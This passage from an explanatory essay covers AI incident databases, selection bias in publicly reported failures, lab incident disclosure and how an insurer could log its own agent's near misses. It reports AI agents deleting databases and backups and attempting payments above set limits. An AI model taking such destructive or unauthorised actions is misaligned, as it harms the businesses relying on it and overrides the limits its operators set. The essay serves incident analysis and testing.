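Six deployment failures can't show how often AI products fail, because nobody counts the deployments that run without incident. They are also a poor basis for choosing between the three views. When a buyer tests a product and rejects it, that success for testing usually goes unreported. Contract disputes often end in private settlements. A deleted database attracts attention and has an obvious remedy, so any collection of public cases tends to make limits look especially good.

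Incident databases contain many more cases. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects reports of harm, mostly from the press, and an OECD monitor gathers them automatically from the news. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, including one for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but its cases could still be useful leads.

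A larger collection of incidents can still mislead anyone who treats its counts as rates. Suppose it records 20 cases of an AI model deleting a database and 20 of a model giving a customer a wrong answer. If one deletion in five becomes public, but only one wrong answer in a thousand, the true totals are 100 deletions and 20,000 wrong answers. An insurer that used the recorded counts to divide its testing budget equally between the two would be relying on which failures journalists choose to report.

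If California's figures are right, OpenAI disclosed 27 of more than 80 incidents and about two thirds remained private, even though OpenAI was under far more scrutiny than an ordinary deployer. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants labs to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the labs' investigations. This would make the public record more complete for labs, but not for the companies that use their models.

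Buyers can get the most from a database by using it as a list of failures to test for. An insurer could spend an afternoon collecting 30 cases that involve payments, customer advice or access to files, and ask whether its own controls would have stopped each one. After reading the PocketOS case, its engineers would check that the claims agent can't delete the backups.

The insurer has to keep its own log, including near misses, to estimate how often its agent fails. Suppose its payment system blocks six payments above the limit in 60,000 runs. The agent has then attempted such a payment about once every 10,000 runs, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 4,600. A public database would probably contain none of those six attempts, since no money left the company, and it would not record the 59,994 runs in which nothing went wrong.
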